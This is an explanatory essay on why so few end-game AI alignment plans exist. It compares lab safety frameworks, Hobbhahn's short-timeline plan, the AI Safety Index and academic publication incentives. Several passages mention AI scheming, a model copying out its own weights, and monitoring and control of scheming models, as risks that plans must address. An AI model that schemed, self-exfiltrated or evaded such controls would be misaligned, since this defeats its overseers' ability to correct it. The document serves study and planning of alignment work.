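# Why few researchers write end-game alignment plans: the incentives in academia and industry

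## What an end-game alignment plan is, and how few there are

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Developers of today's chatbots and coding agents do this mostly through training. People or other AI models rate a system's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. Many researchers expect it to stop working once AI systems do things that the people checking them can't understand, because a system could then behave well under inspection while pursuing a different goal, which researchers call scheming.

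The most capable AI systems come from a few companies known as frontier labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work, and then superintelligence, AI that surpasses them. Their safety teams do a good deal of the world's alignment research, and university groups and nonprofits do much of the rest.

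A lot of the argument about where that research should lead happens outside journals, on three websites. LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI, where readers vote and comment on essays. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for alignment researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them now count AI risk among their top priorities. People on these sites often complain that hardly anyone has written down how the whole effort is supposed to end.

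An end-game alignment plan (end-game plan for short) is a written account of every main step from today's training methods to AI at or above human level that people have good reason to trust. A reader should be able to see the plan's assumptions and what has to go right at each step.

### Documents that pass for plans

People in the field use the word "plan" loosely, and a good part of the disagreement over how many plans exist comes from that.

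A research agenda, for instance, lists the problems a person or group intends to work on, without claiming that solving them would be enough to make AI safe. Anthropic's essay "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) contains one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, the essay names six lines of research, including reading a model's internal workings and testing for dangerous failures. Anthropic could make good progress on all six and still not know whether its next model was safe.

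A safety framework is a company policy that ties safeguards to measured capability levels. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a LessWrong guide to these policies, covers the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, OpenAI tests models for their ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the improvement of AI itself. OpenAI may release a model that reaches the "High" level only with safeguards against severe harm, and it promises to pause training on one that reaches "Critical". These rules set out when to stop, whereas an end-game plan would have to describe the work, after the pause begins, that makes a Critical model trustworthy.

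Safety cases are narrower still, because each is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one particular system is safe enough in one particular use. Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish arguments that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm from arguments that the company would catch it if it tried. Anthropic has published partial drafts under the title "Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components", where ASL-4 is the fourth level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model could be. An end-game plan would probably require a safety case for each generation of systems, but a safety case for one model doesn't explain how to build the next.

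Forecast scenarios describe what the writer expects to happen. Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) opens with a short one in which an AI can replace a top researcher at a frontier lab by 2027, companies run between ten thousand and a million automated researchers by 2028, and billions of AIs with superhuman abilities work in every part of society by 2030. The scenario doesn't describe anyone making decisions. Plans and scenarios can be hard to tell apart, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled a 2026 publication "AI 2040: Plan A", but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) introduced it as a scenario in *AISN #77*.

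BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has published a checklist for judging whether something is a real plan. BlueDot defines a plan as a set of proposed actions that answers the question "who does what, when, how and why?" The "why" covers both how the actions contribute to the overall goal and what would motivate whoever has to take them. BlueDot avoids the word "strategy" because people tend to take it to mean a list of goals.

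This checklist has four essential properties (SAFE). A plan should be *sufficient*, meaning that the world ends up in a good state if people carry out all the actions. It should be *action-orientated*, which rules out forecasts. It should be *feasible*, which for BlueDot generally excludes plans that need powerful actors to act strongly against their own interests. And it should be *encompassing*, covering all the actions needed and not just those for one country or the next two years. Five more properties (CRISP) are desirable: a plan should be clear, robust when parts of it break, informed by evidence, specific enough for people to see whether they have a role, and positive about the future it leads to.

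BlueDot's standard is demanding, and in one respect stricter than the definition of an end-game alignment plan, because it says a plan should also deal with misuse of AI and authoritarian rule. A plan could explain every step to a trustworthy superintelligence and still fail because it didn't say who would control it. The criteria are also hard to meet together, because a plan that covers more problems needs more actors, which makes it more likely that one of them would have to act against its interests. BlueDot considers most AI safety plans "pretty bad", and many of them are only goals or vague principles.

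### Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan

Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models. In January 2025 he posted *What's the short timeline plan?*, which he described as a low-effort post. He said he wrote it because detailed public plans were lacking. He knew of shorter lists by Sam Bowman and Holden Karnofsky but thought them insufficient for the stakes, and added that neither man had meant his list as a full plan.

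Hobbhahn asks what he should tell a frontier lab if it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it, provided the plan delayed the lab by no more than three months. That limit rules out a long pause. He also assumes no scientific breakthrough in alignment, no major treaty or big new law, and no change in the basic design of AI systems. These constraints leave improved versions of the tools that researchers already had.

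From there he works backwards to two minimum requirements. The first is that the lab keeps its model weights secure. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without any of the lab's precautions. A foreign government might steal them, or the model might copy itself out of the lab. Either way, the lab's alignment work would lose most of its value, because nobody could guarantee that the people or systems running the model would apply it.

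The lab also has to be sure that the first AI to speed up alignment research substantially (Hobbhahn suggests a factor of ten) is not scheming successfully, because the rest of the plan depends on it. In his default picture, the lab uses that AI to do something like a hundred years of human safety research in less than one, then uses the results to make the next system trustworthy. The human researchers therefore need one research assistant, about as capable as they are, whose work they can rely on, rather than having to solve alignment for superintelligence themselves.

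Hobbhahn sorts the measures into two layers. He thinks any plan without the higher-priority ones would very likely end in catastrophe. The lab should keep its models' reasoning in a form that people can read, monitor both the reasoning and the actions closely, and limit the damage that even a scheming model could do. It also needs a much better understanding of why and when models scheme, tests that show whether all these precautions work, and strong physical and computer security. The lower-priority layer has better everyday alignment training, continued basic research, more openness from companies about their safety reasoning, and a company culture that puts safety first, from the leadership to the interns. He adds that a great plan would have a third, fourth and fifth layer, which he leaves out, and he compares his own plan to a car design that includes brakes but not seatbelts.

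Hobbhahn is frank about what is missing:

- He does not say how much risk he expects, where exactly it comes from, or how much a lab should be willing to spend on reducing it. A better plan would connect those figures to the actions.
- He stacks precautions on top of each other without evidence that they fail independently. If the same clever model can get past two safeguards by the same trick, having both adds little.
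- Some of the assumptions clash. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse the extra cost of keeping its models' reasoning readable.
- He is not a security expert, and he doubts that a lab could reach the level of safety culture he wants in the time available.
- Every section is a sketch that could be its own fifty-page report.

A reader commented that the plan also leaves out governments almost entirely. In the reader's view, Hobbhahn had written it for a world in which governments stay uninvolved and safety depends entirely on technical tools. A plan for a world with active governments would instead focus on work such as briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what the trailing companies should do if one lab pulls far ahead.

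Hobbhahn's post has a starting point, an order of priority, stated assumptions and a mechanism that links the near term to the end game, which is more than most documents in the field offer. The plan is weakest on the end game itself, because it covers the path to a trusted AI researcher at roughly human level and leaves the remaining steps to that researcher. People can reasonably disagree about whether this delegation is a step or a gap. Hobbhahn thought his suggestions were far from sufficient. He asked frontier labs to publish their own detailed plans and suggested a prize for the best short-timeline plan. Someone announced a contest for better plans that July.

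### How many plans people have found

The evidence on how many end-game alignment plans exist is mostly informal. It comes from people who looked for a plan and were surprised by how little they found.

In April 2025 a LessWrong user tried to compile every written plan for making AGI go well and asked readers to name any that were missing. *What AI safety plans are there?* has eight entries. Three are company documents, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The others include Hobbhahn's post, another LessWrong post from the same month called "Planning for Extreme AI Risks", an analysis by Karnofsky, and a pair of texts connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The compiler says the MIRI texts only touch on that group's plan. Readers suggested only a few additions, such as a website of mostly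 partial technical proposals and a set of scenarios by MIRI's governance team. A forum appeal is not a systematic search and will miss anything that LessWrong's readers do not read, but these are the readers most likely to know of an end-game plan.

*All the labs AI safety plans*, a guide to the position as of September 2025, is good evidence that the companies had published safety policies, but rather weak evidence that they had published end-game alignment plans. The three "plans" it covers are the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The guide finds that all three involve testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards when the tests come back positive. They also give more attention to people misusing AI than to misaligned AI. Anthropic's framework had not yet defined the safeguards for its fourth safety level.

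*I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, an EA Forum post that began as a course project, had already reached that conclusion about the same three frameworks. It argues that they are not plans under any sensible definition, but something closer to a "plan to make a plan". By its standard, a real plan would name the tests a company will run and when, the score that triggers a given safeguard, and the evidence that the test detects the danger and the safeguard contains it. The post predates the 2025 revisions, so its specific complaints are out of date. It also fairly concedes that the companies had not advertised these documents as plans and might have better ones that the public never sees. Its standard is really one for a well-specified safety framework, and a company could meet it without any account of how to align a system smarter than its staff.

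A newcomer to full-time AI safety work went to an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to learn the field's overall plan, and spoke to around thirty people who worked on AI. They did not agree on a plan, and many did not think of their own projects as parts of one. The newcomer later went through the publications of strategy organisations and the posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and found many plans for particular problems but no complete plan that the field supported. The conversations were not a survey, and a field could have several complete plans on paper without agreeing on which to follow. Still, if a complete and well-known plan had existed, at least some of the thirty would probably have mentioned it.

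### The AI Safety Index

The most methodical evidence covers only companies. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect public documents from the leading AI developers, survey the companies, and sort the results into grading sheets. A panel of outside experts then gives each company a letter grade in each of six areas, using fixed descriptions of what an A or an F looks like. Each reviewer grades only the areas that fit their expertise and decides how to weigh the indicators within them, and the final grade is the average. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies, with 37 indicators and seven reviewers, and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies answered the survey.

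One of the six areas is "existential safety", meaning preparedness for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D each and failed the other five companies. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI rose to D+, Google DeepMind stayed at D, and the other six companies (Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the newly added Mistral) got an F.

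These grades are a poor guide to how many companies have plans. Only one of the area's four indicators concerns a company's published strategy. The other three cover monitoring of the company's own AI systems, safety research, and support for outside researchers. The reviewers placed the top three companies above the rest because of their research record and their support for others. The move from D to D+ doesn't show that anyone wrote a plan in between, since the difference is small and the panel's membership had changed.

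The strategy indicator is more useful. The institute's staff looked for published strategies with three parts: a technical plan for alignment and control, a plan for the period in which AI overtakes people (including criteria for halting), and an account of who would govern such systems afterwards. They found no qualifying strategy at any of the nine companies. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each begin "No explicit strategy found" and then list the documents that came closest. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had an internal strategy but had not published it.

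The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, opposes developing AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, as *Our Position on AI* (2024) states. It also runs a campaign, announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Endorsing the campaign's statement is one of the 37 indicators, although it counts toward a company's grade for information sharing and not for existential safety. An organisation that wants superintelligence stopped has little reason to be generous to the companies building it. Some of the reviewers, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, were also prominent critics of the labs' approach.

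That is a reason to discount the harsher adjectives in the index, but a weaker reason to doubt its finding about strategies, which anyone can check. The institute names the documents it considered, and a company that had published a full plan could refute the entry by pointing to that plan.

### Why the count depends on the definition

Whether Google DeepMind has an end-game alignment plan depends on how one defines a plan. *What AI safety plans are there?* defines it as "if we do these things and they all work, then we will be okay", and counts Google as the only company that has one. Its entry for Google links to a blog post about Google DeepMind's paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security". The Future of Life Institute considered the same paper but called it a research agenda and recorded no explicit strategy.

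Both readings are defensible. Against misalignment, the paper proposes training the model to be aligned, surrounding it with security measures in case the training fails, and using safety cases to decide on deployment. This counts as a plan if a plan only has to be a set of measures that would be enough if they worked. But the paper addresses only two of the four kinds of risk it lists, misuse and misalignment, and leaves aside honest mistakes and the risks that arise from interactions among many actors and AI systems. It would fail the "sufficient" criterion on BlueDot's checklist. The paper is also the work of the company's safety team, and the institute distinguishes researchers' proposals from strategies declared by a company's leadership.

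There are perhaps a dozen plans if we count every document that someone has called one, and all three leading labs have one. Only one company has a plan whose measures would suffice if they worked. A few essays by individuals might also qualify, though Hobbhahn, who wrote one of the best known, would not claim that his does. The institute found that none of nine companies had an explicit strategy for alignment or control. Russell sets a still stricter standard in a statement reproduced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). He asks for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the level he cites for nuclear reactors. No company has published a plan that quantifies that risk.

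These counts cover only public documents. Z.ai's answer to the survey illustrates that a lab can have a strategy without publishing it, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether a lab with no public plan has written a private one.

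## Incentives, difficulty or low value: three explanations compared

People tend to give one of three explanations for why so few end-game plans exist. The difficulty explanation is that nobody knows enough to write a plan that would work. The low-value explanation is that plans go out of date so quickly that researchers do better to skip them and learn as they go. The incentive explanation is that some people could write a useful plan but do other work because they would gain little or lose something by writing it.

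The right remedy depends on the explanation. Prizes and jobs for planners would help only if incentives are a large part of the problem. If knowledge is missing, the field needs more research before anyone can plan, and if plans have little value, their scarcity is not a problem. More than one explanation can also be true, each for different people.

### Nobody knows enough

In his 2025 LessWrong post *Call for suggestions*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak asked readers what to teach in a graduate course on AI safety. One reader suggested value alignment, the problem of giving a model the values you want and being certain that it has them. An alignment researcher replied that many people, himself included, had thought about how to simply solve value alignment and "realized they were not prepared to write down a solution". He said they then turned to parts of the problem, hoping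 to make some progress on what makes it hard, without a complete plan for solving it.

He compared this to P versus NP, a famous open question about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Complexity theorists, who study such questions, have proved that many classes of methods cannot settle it. Those who care about the answer therefore tend to work on something that looks only loosely related but that someone will have to resolve first or along the way. He added that complexity theorists consider it "slightly cringe" to say that you are trying to solve P versus NP.

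The comparison is limited because alignment has no proofs of this kind. Another reader in the same thread suggested teaching the "barriers" to alignment but conceded that they would be much less crisp than the mathematical ones. One candidate is that people may get only one attempt at a safe, fully superhuman AI, which would rule out any method that requires observing such a system first. Someone who replied to the researcher thought his comparison was generally correct but guessed that alignment would be easier than P versus NP, and admitted that this guess might come from ignorance. The same person complained that no good resource clearly explains the hard part of alignment. If that is true, researchers who want to write a plan have no agreed problem to solve.

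Writing a plan doesn't require solving alignment first. An author can write that a certain step needs a test for scheming that nobody has invented yet, and then say what the lab should do if nobody invents it. Hobbhahn's short-timeline plan works roughly like this, so it is possible to write a step-by-step account. The more plausible version of the difficulty explanation is that nobody can write one that still works once someone fills in the details.

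Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued that people describe their alignment plans too abstractly to show whether they would work safely. When he asks for details, the plan usually turns out to be too weak to be useful or too dangerous to try. Some authors also never specify what task their AI is supposed to do. They can then picture a weak system when asked about danger and a strong one when asked about usefulness, without describing one system that is both safe and useful.

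If Yudkowsky is right, plans are vague because no set of details works. But an author who feared embarrassment would also write vaguely, since a vague plan is harder to refute. The vagueness of existing plans is therefore poor evidence for choosing between the difficulty and incentives explanations.

### Plans are not worth writing

OpenAI has defended a version of the low-value view. Its March 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* rejects "working backward from hypothetical end states", the method Hobbhahn used, in favour of small steps with constant measurement and testing.

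OpenAI's reasoning depends on how it expects AI to develop. It used to picture AGI as a single moment when toy systems would become world-changing ones. Developers would then have to prepare everything beforehand and treat weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI says it took this approach when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

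The company also expects that no single method will be enough, so it layers several, hoping that things would go badly wrong only if all of them failed. This approach is compatible with having a plan, though it is sometimes offered as an alternative to one. Hobbhahn's plan also has layers. The claim that progress will be gradual enough to learn from would, if true, be a better argument against planning.

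OpenAI presents this view partly as a lesson from its own past, but its account of that past is disputed. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the document was strong given its assumptions but strongly disagreed with several of them.

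A more general defence of iteration doesn't rely on OpenAI's history. A safety researcher on LessWrong remarked that AI companies have no specific alignment plans and mostly hope to iterate, and that this is reasonable in principle because many fields make progress that way. The companies also have no plans for many of the problems they will face in making AI more capable over the next few years, and expect to solve them as they arise.

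The same researcher pointed to two drawbacks. First, when a company makes no specific proposal, outsiders find it harder to demonstrate a specific flaw. Second, many alignment methods work on today's models but may stop working on much smarter ones, which nobody can yet test directly. The second drawback seems to me the main crux. Iteration works when people can see a failure and can still fix it, and a model that schemes successfully would prevent both.

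Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent a couple of decades in cognitive neuroscience, accepts much of the case for iteration but still wants plans. He likes the saying, usually credited to Dwight Eisenhower, that plans are worthless but planning is everything. He describes the field's unspoken plan as studying current networks, using governance and control (measures that stop a model from doing harm even if it is scheming) to gain time, and writing the real plan once AGI is closer and researchers know what kind of system they have to align. Herd calls this perfectly reasonable unless AGI may arrive soon. If it may, he thinks it is already time to write the plan, and that people know enough about the likely system to start.

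Herd sees the benefit of planning in what it makes planners think through. Many people hope that today's training methods will carry over to AGI because current models behave fairly well. He would like someone to write out that hope as a full plan, because he expects the attempt to show that it fails. The author would then have learned something important, even though the plan would be useless as instructions.

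Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related case in 2022 on behalf of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. OpenAI had recently published an approach that relied on AI to help align AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with it but praised the company for stating it, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans. They did not expect events to follow any plan, but they argued that a written plan puts an organisation's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and see what to revise when they learn something new. They were happy for plans to branch where the future was uncertain and to keep sensitive details vague.

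This is a good answer to the complaint that plans go stale, since if a plan states its assumptions, readers can at least see which ones failed. It is a weaker argument for publishing, because a lab could get most of what Herd describes from a private memo or even a series of meetings. One reader of Bensinger's post expected that Anthropic and DeepMind did plenty of strategic thinking without an agreed document. Outside criticism and competition over who has the most sensible plan do require publication, and Bensinger's post describes both as benefits.

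Neither side has much evidence. Herd's view of unplanned science comes from his own career, and OpenAI cannot yet know whether lessons from current systems will carry over to superintelligence. Herd acknowledges the objection that planning takes up the time of scarce researchers. The view that planning has little value looks strongest when applied to a long plan with fixed steps, and fairly weak when applied to a short, branching one that its authors revise every year.

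### The incentive explanation, premise by premise

The incentive explanation needs all four of these claims to be true:

1. Someone is able to write a useful end-game plan.
2. The plan would benefit other people.
3. Its author would capture little of that benefit, or would bear a cost for writing it.
4. This changes what the author does.

According to the difficulty explanation, nobody is able to write a useful plan. Whether that is true depends largely on what counts as useful. Perhaps nobody can write a plan that would be enough to make superintelligence safe, but quite a few people can probably write one that exposes a bad assumption or helps a lab prioritize its work. According to the low-value explanation, others would not benefit from a plan even if someone wrote it.

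The claim about rewards is easier to believe. Once a plan is public, every lab can use it without paying the author, and a lab that uses only one good idea from it may not credit the author. Herd adds that nobody in science, including alignment, has the job of producing a plan for a whole field. Grantmakers think about useful directions, but they don't typically write plans for reaching a goal by a given date.

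Weak rewards explain the scarcity of end-game plans only if some researchers who don't write them now would do so if the rewards were better. Some researchers' choices don't depend on rewards. One may write a plan because she fears a catastrophe and wants to prevent it, even though she knows the plan will do nothing for her career. Another may be unwilling to write a plan for any reward because she finds experiments more interesting.

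An example with invented numbers shows how the claims fit together. Suppose a researcher has six months and can write either an end-game plan or two empirical papers. Each paper has a 60% chance of acceptance at a major conference. An accepted paper is worth 10 units to her career and a rejected one is worth 3, so she can expect 2 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3) = 14.4 units from the two papers. Other people gain 5 units from each paper, or 10 in total.

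The plan is more of a gamble:

| What happens to the plan | Chance | Gain to the researcher | Gain to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs and researchers use it widely | 10% | 30 | 300 |
| People ignore it | 60% | 1 | 0 |
| Critics find a serious flaw | 30% | −5 | 20 |
| Expected value | | 2.1 | 36 |

Even the flawed plan helps others, because they learn that one approach doesn't work. In expectation, the plan is worth more than three times as much to them as the papers are. But the researcher herself gains about seven times as much from the papers, so she writes those if she cares only about her career.

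She may also care about everyone else. Suppose she gives each unit of benefit to her own career a weight of 1 and each unit of benefit to others a weight of *w*. She then prefers the plan if 2.1 + 36*w* is greater than 14.4 + 10*w*, which is true when *w* is above roughly 0.47. So with the same incentives, a researcher who cares half as much about others' gains as about her own would write the plan, but one who cares a quarter as much wouldn't.

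The other two explanations, difficulty and low value, change different numbers. If planning is much harder than she thinks, the chance of a widely used plan might be 1% instead of 10%, with people ignoring the plan in the other 9% of cases. If plans go out of date, a widely used one might bring others 30 units instead of 300. Either change lowers the expected gain to others from 36 to 9, slightly less than they would get from the papers. She would still have a career reason to avoid the plan, but avoiding it would no longer leave others worse off.

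Suppose a funder offers a prize worth 15 units to anyone who completes a plan. Writing the plan then becomes her better career move in all three versions, but other people benefit from the switch only in the original version. A prize could therefore produce many new plans whichever explanation is correct, and the funder would have to check whether any were useful.

### Who stays and who leaves

A field can also end up short of plans without anyone responding to a reward. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how this can happen. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each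 other to help a human judge find the truth.

Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, realizes she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob produces some toy results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and funders continue to pay him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has made progress on any problem that is likely to decide whether humanity survives. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure how it affects humanity's chances. If this happens many times, most of the people left in the field work on easier problems.

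This is a selection effect. Alice honestly tried the hard problem and left because she was stuck, not because she calculated that a different topic would bring greater rewards. The distinction between selection and incentives is less clear when funders are involved. Wentworth mentions that Alice might instead keep going until her funders see no results and stop her funding. A student who sees this happen and therefore picks Bob's topic is responding to an incentive.

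Wentworth is writing about hard research problems in general, so applying the argument to end-game plans is an inference. The inference is fairly natural, because someone writing such a plan has to face the hard problems and may have nothing to show after several months.

Wentworth applies the same idea to companies. In his story, a lab chief who wants to win the race to AGI also needs a safety strategy, and consults two prominent safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. The other holds views that, on a loose reading, might sometimes permit it. The chief adopts the more permissive view, and the version that spreads through the lab is even more permissive. Wentworth gives no evidence about how any real company chose. If something like this happens, labs would lack certain plans even when people had written them, because nobody there would sponsor a plan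 that required slowing down.

Wentworth concedes the most important objection, that the easy problems may be the right ones to work on. His selection model explains why people crowd into tractable work, but it would produce the same field whether or not those problems were the right ones. Anyone who calls this crowding a mistake needs a separate argument that the work is useless.

One commenter on the essay compared alignment with AI capabilities, where sceptics long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that made no progress on real intelligence. The commenter granted that most papers in that field were useless for building AGI, but argued that the field still advanced alarmingly fast, partly through work that did not look like an attack on the hard problem. Wentworth replied that in alignment even the most celebrated work is bad, and the commenter answered that capabilities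 researchers had also ignored some of their most important papers at first. They partly agreed about interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, which Wentworth thought might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times more time than it seems to have.

Another commenter objected to the example itself because nobody has proved that debate or eliciting latent knowledge must fail. Alice may have given up at the first serious difficulty. If so, the field is also losing people who could have made progress.

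Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, so he adds a psychological explanation. In his example, a newcomer called Carol glimpses the core of a problem, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for example by saying that near-term AIs will solve the harder version. One reader doubted that this happens, since people in the field reward those who raise important new difficulties. Another thought a more common failure was that people never ask what it would take for superintelligence to go well. A prize might at least get those people to ask.

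### What each explanation predicts

If difficulty is the main obstacle, the best plans should come from the people with the deepest technical understanding, and different authors should get stuck at the same steps. If incentives are the main obstacle, authors should mostly be people with little to lose or an unusual reason to write, such as senior researchers with secure jobs, outsiders, or employees paid to plan. A selection effect would leave plan-writing mainly to newcomers, many of whom would soon move on to other work. If researchers mostly skip plans because they expect to iterate, those who do write them should be people who expect AGI soon or a sudden jump in capabilities. Hobbhahn's focus on short timelines fits this last pattern, but one author isn't enough evidence to choose between the explanations.

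Where people publish their plans is also evidence, since authors who fear for their reputations would probably prefer informal venues and modest labels, as Hobbhahn did when he described his plan as a low-effort post. Private documents would be better evidence. If the drawbacks come mainly from publishing, labs should have internal plans that are much better than their public ones. If nobody knows enough, or labs see no point in planning, the internal plans should be missing too. In 2022, Yudkowsky had the impression that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a secret plan, but he was an outsider to both.

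The timing of plans can help distinguish the explanations, even for people who can't see inside a lab. If researchers know too little to write good plans, plans should improve after research advances, even when rewards stay the same. If they are waiting to learn what kind of AGI they will have to align, plans should appear as it gets closer. If the incentives are too weak, good plans should follow soon after someone starts to pay for them or give credit for writing them. If the cause is a selection effect, good plans would take longer to follow, because funders would first have to keep people like Alice in the field or recruit others who can make progress on her problem.

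Few people have tried changing the rewards, so the few who wrote plans anyway are more useful as evidence. AI-Plans, a website that lists alignment plans and their weaknesses, made one small attempt. According to its page on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, its first "Critique-a-Thon" offered $500 in prizes, and a private donor gave $2,000 toward prizes for the next two. The contests rewarded criticism of plans, and the combined prize money would not have paid anyone for six months of work.

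## Publication norms that reward incremental results

A researcher who considers writing a plan for a few hundred dollars in prize money has to weigh that money against the rewards of ordinary research, which in machine learning come mostly from conference papers.

### How a machine-learning career is scored

The most prestigious outlets in machine learning are annual conferences, not journals. Two of the largest are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Authors submit a complete paper, a few reviewers score it without knowing who wrote it, and the organisers accept or reject it within a few months.

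People who hire researchers rarely have time to read everything an applicant has written, so they tend to count the applicant's papers at top conferences, citations, and first authorships, which by convention go to whoever did most of the work. A doctoral student has perhaps five years to build this record, and a postdoctoral researcher often has two or three. These measures favour people who finish many papers quickly. If ten people spend a year on one plan, only one can be first author, whereas if each wrote a separate paper, all ten could be.

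Acceptance rates also encourage incremental work. ICML accepted 3,260 papers for its main track in 2025, or 27% of submissions. *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm*, a forum post by root, relays official figures showing that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, or about 24.5%. Suppose a researcher can spend a year on either one big paper or three small ones, and each has the average chance at NeurIPS. The big paper gives her a 24.5% chance of an acceptance. With three small papers, her chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.755³, or about 57%, if the decisions are independent. Authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, so the real gap is smaller, but splitting the work is still safer.

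### An end-game plan in front of reviewers

The main tracks at NeurIPS and ICML are for original research and novel results. NeurIPS reviewers in 2025 scored papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality, according to Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics. The same site's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists more specific headings, including evidence for the paper's claims, methods and evaluation, theoretical claims, and the design of experiments.

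Suppose Hobbhahn had submitted his short-timeline plan to ICML. Its central claim is roughly that a lab that takes the plan's measures has a decent chance of getting an AI researcher it can trust. Nobody can test that claim as a whole before someone builds such an AI. Hobbhahn could cite experiments on individual safeguards, but a reviewer could fairly object that they don't show the safeguards are enough together.

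The evaluation heading would be even harder. Machine-learning researchers usually compare a new method with a baseline, an existing method run on the same test. The obvious baseline for a plan is whatever the lab would otherwise have done, and nobody has a score for that. Hobbhahn would also have no theorem or experiment to present.

Length is a problem too. ICML's 2025 author instructions limit the main body to eight pages but allow unlimited appendices. Hobbhahn's sketch would be far longer if he filled it in. To fit the limit, he could move most of the detail into appendices or compress each step until readers couldn't tell how it was supposed to work.

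The breadth of the plan, from computer security to company culture, creates another difficulty. A security expert would probably find the security section thin, and a monitoring expert would say the same about the monitoring section. Both could be right, even if nobody could have covered all these subjects in more depth in the space available.

The natural response is to divide the plan into separate papers. A paper on one monitoring technique could have an experiment, a baseline and a clear result, and it would have a much better chance of acceptance. But the parts that make the work a plan would not fit in any of these papers: the order of priorities, how the steps depend on each other, and the claim that the steps are together enough.

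### What authors of highly cited papers emphasise

The best-known evidence on the field's values is "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022) by Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues. They read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers and labelled sentences by the values each expressed. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value in the study's 2021 preprint, appearing in 87% of the papers. Other common values included generalisation (whether a method works beyond the cases its authors tried), efficiency and novelty. *Metaethical Perspectives* also describes a feedback loop in which researchers' emphasis on performance draws later researchers toward the same kind of work.

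The emphasis on performance that Birhane and colleagues found in highly cited papers fits the claim that the field rewards measurable improvements, but it is weak evidence that reviewers reject anything else. They had no comparison group of ignored or rejected papers, so we can't tell whether this emphasis helped papers succeed or was common everywhere. We can also learn little from their sample about recent changes to the conferences.

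A newer study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), used software to trace values over time in a wider set of abstracts. It left for future work whether those values are correlated with citations, funding or seniority. The incentive explanation depends on that link, because a value that everyone mentions may still have little effect on anyone's career.

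Researchers in the field do complain about its priorities. In a position paper that ICML accepted in 2026, Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez argued that machine-learning research is splitting into benchmark-driven engineering and idealised theory, and neglecting ideas in between. He proposed valuing an idea for the behaviour it predicts in modern models and designing experiments to look for that behaviour. Even this reform wouldn't help someone writing an end-game plan much, because Diaz-Rodriguez would still expect experiments. Norms like these can change, though. In her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane pointed out that values researchers once treated as obvious or definitional have often shifted.

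### How evaluators score novel proposals

The more careful evidence on how reviewers treat unusual work comes from other sciences. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment within a real grant competition at a US medical school, which asked for new research ideas on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Applicants and evaluators didn't know each other's identities, and the evaluators worked separately.

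More novel proposals got lower scores. The effect was about as large as that of an evaluator's expertise, roughly one point on a ten-point scale. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for the penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a bit more novelty raised the score.

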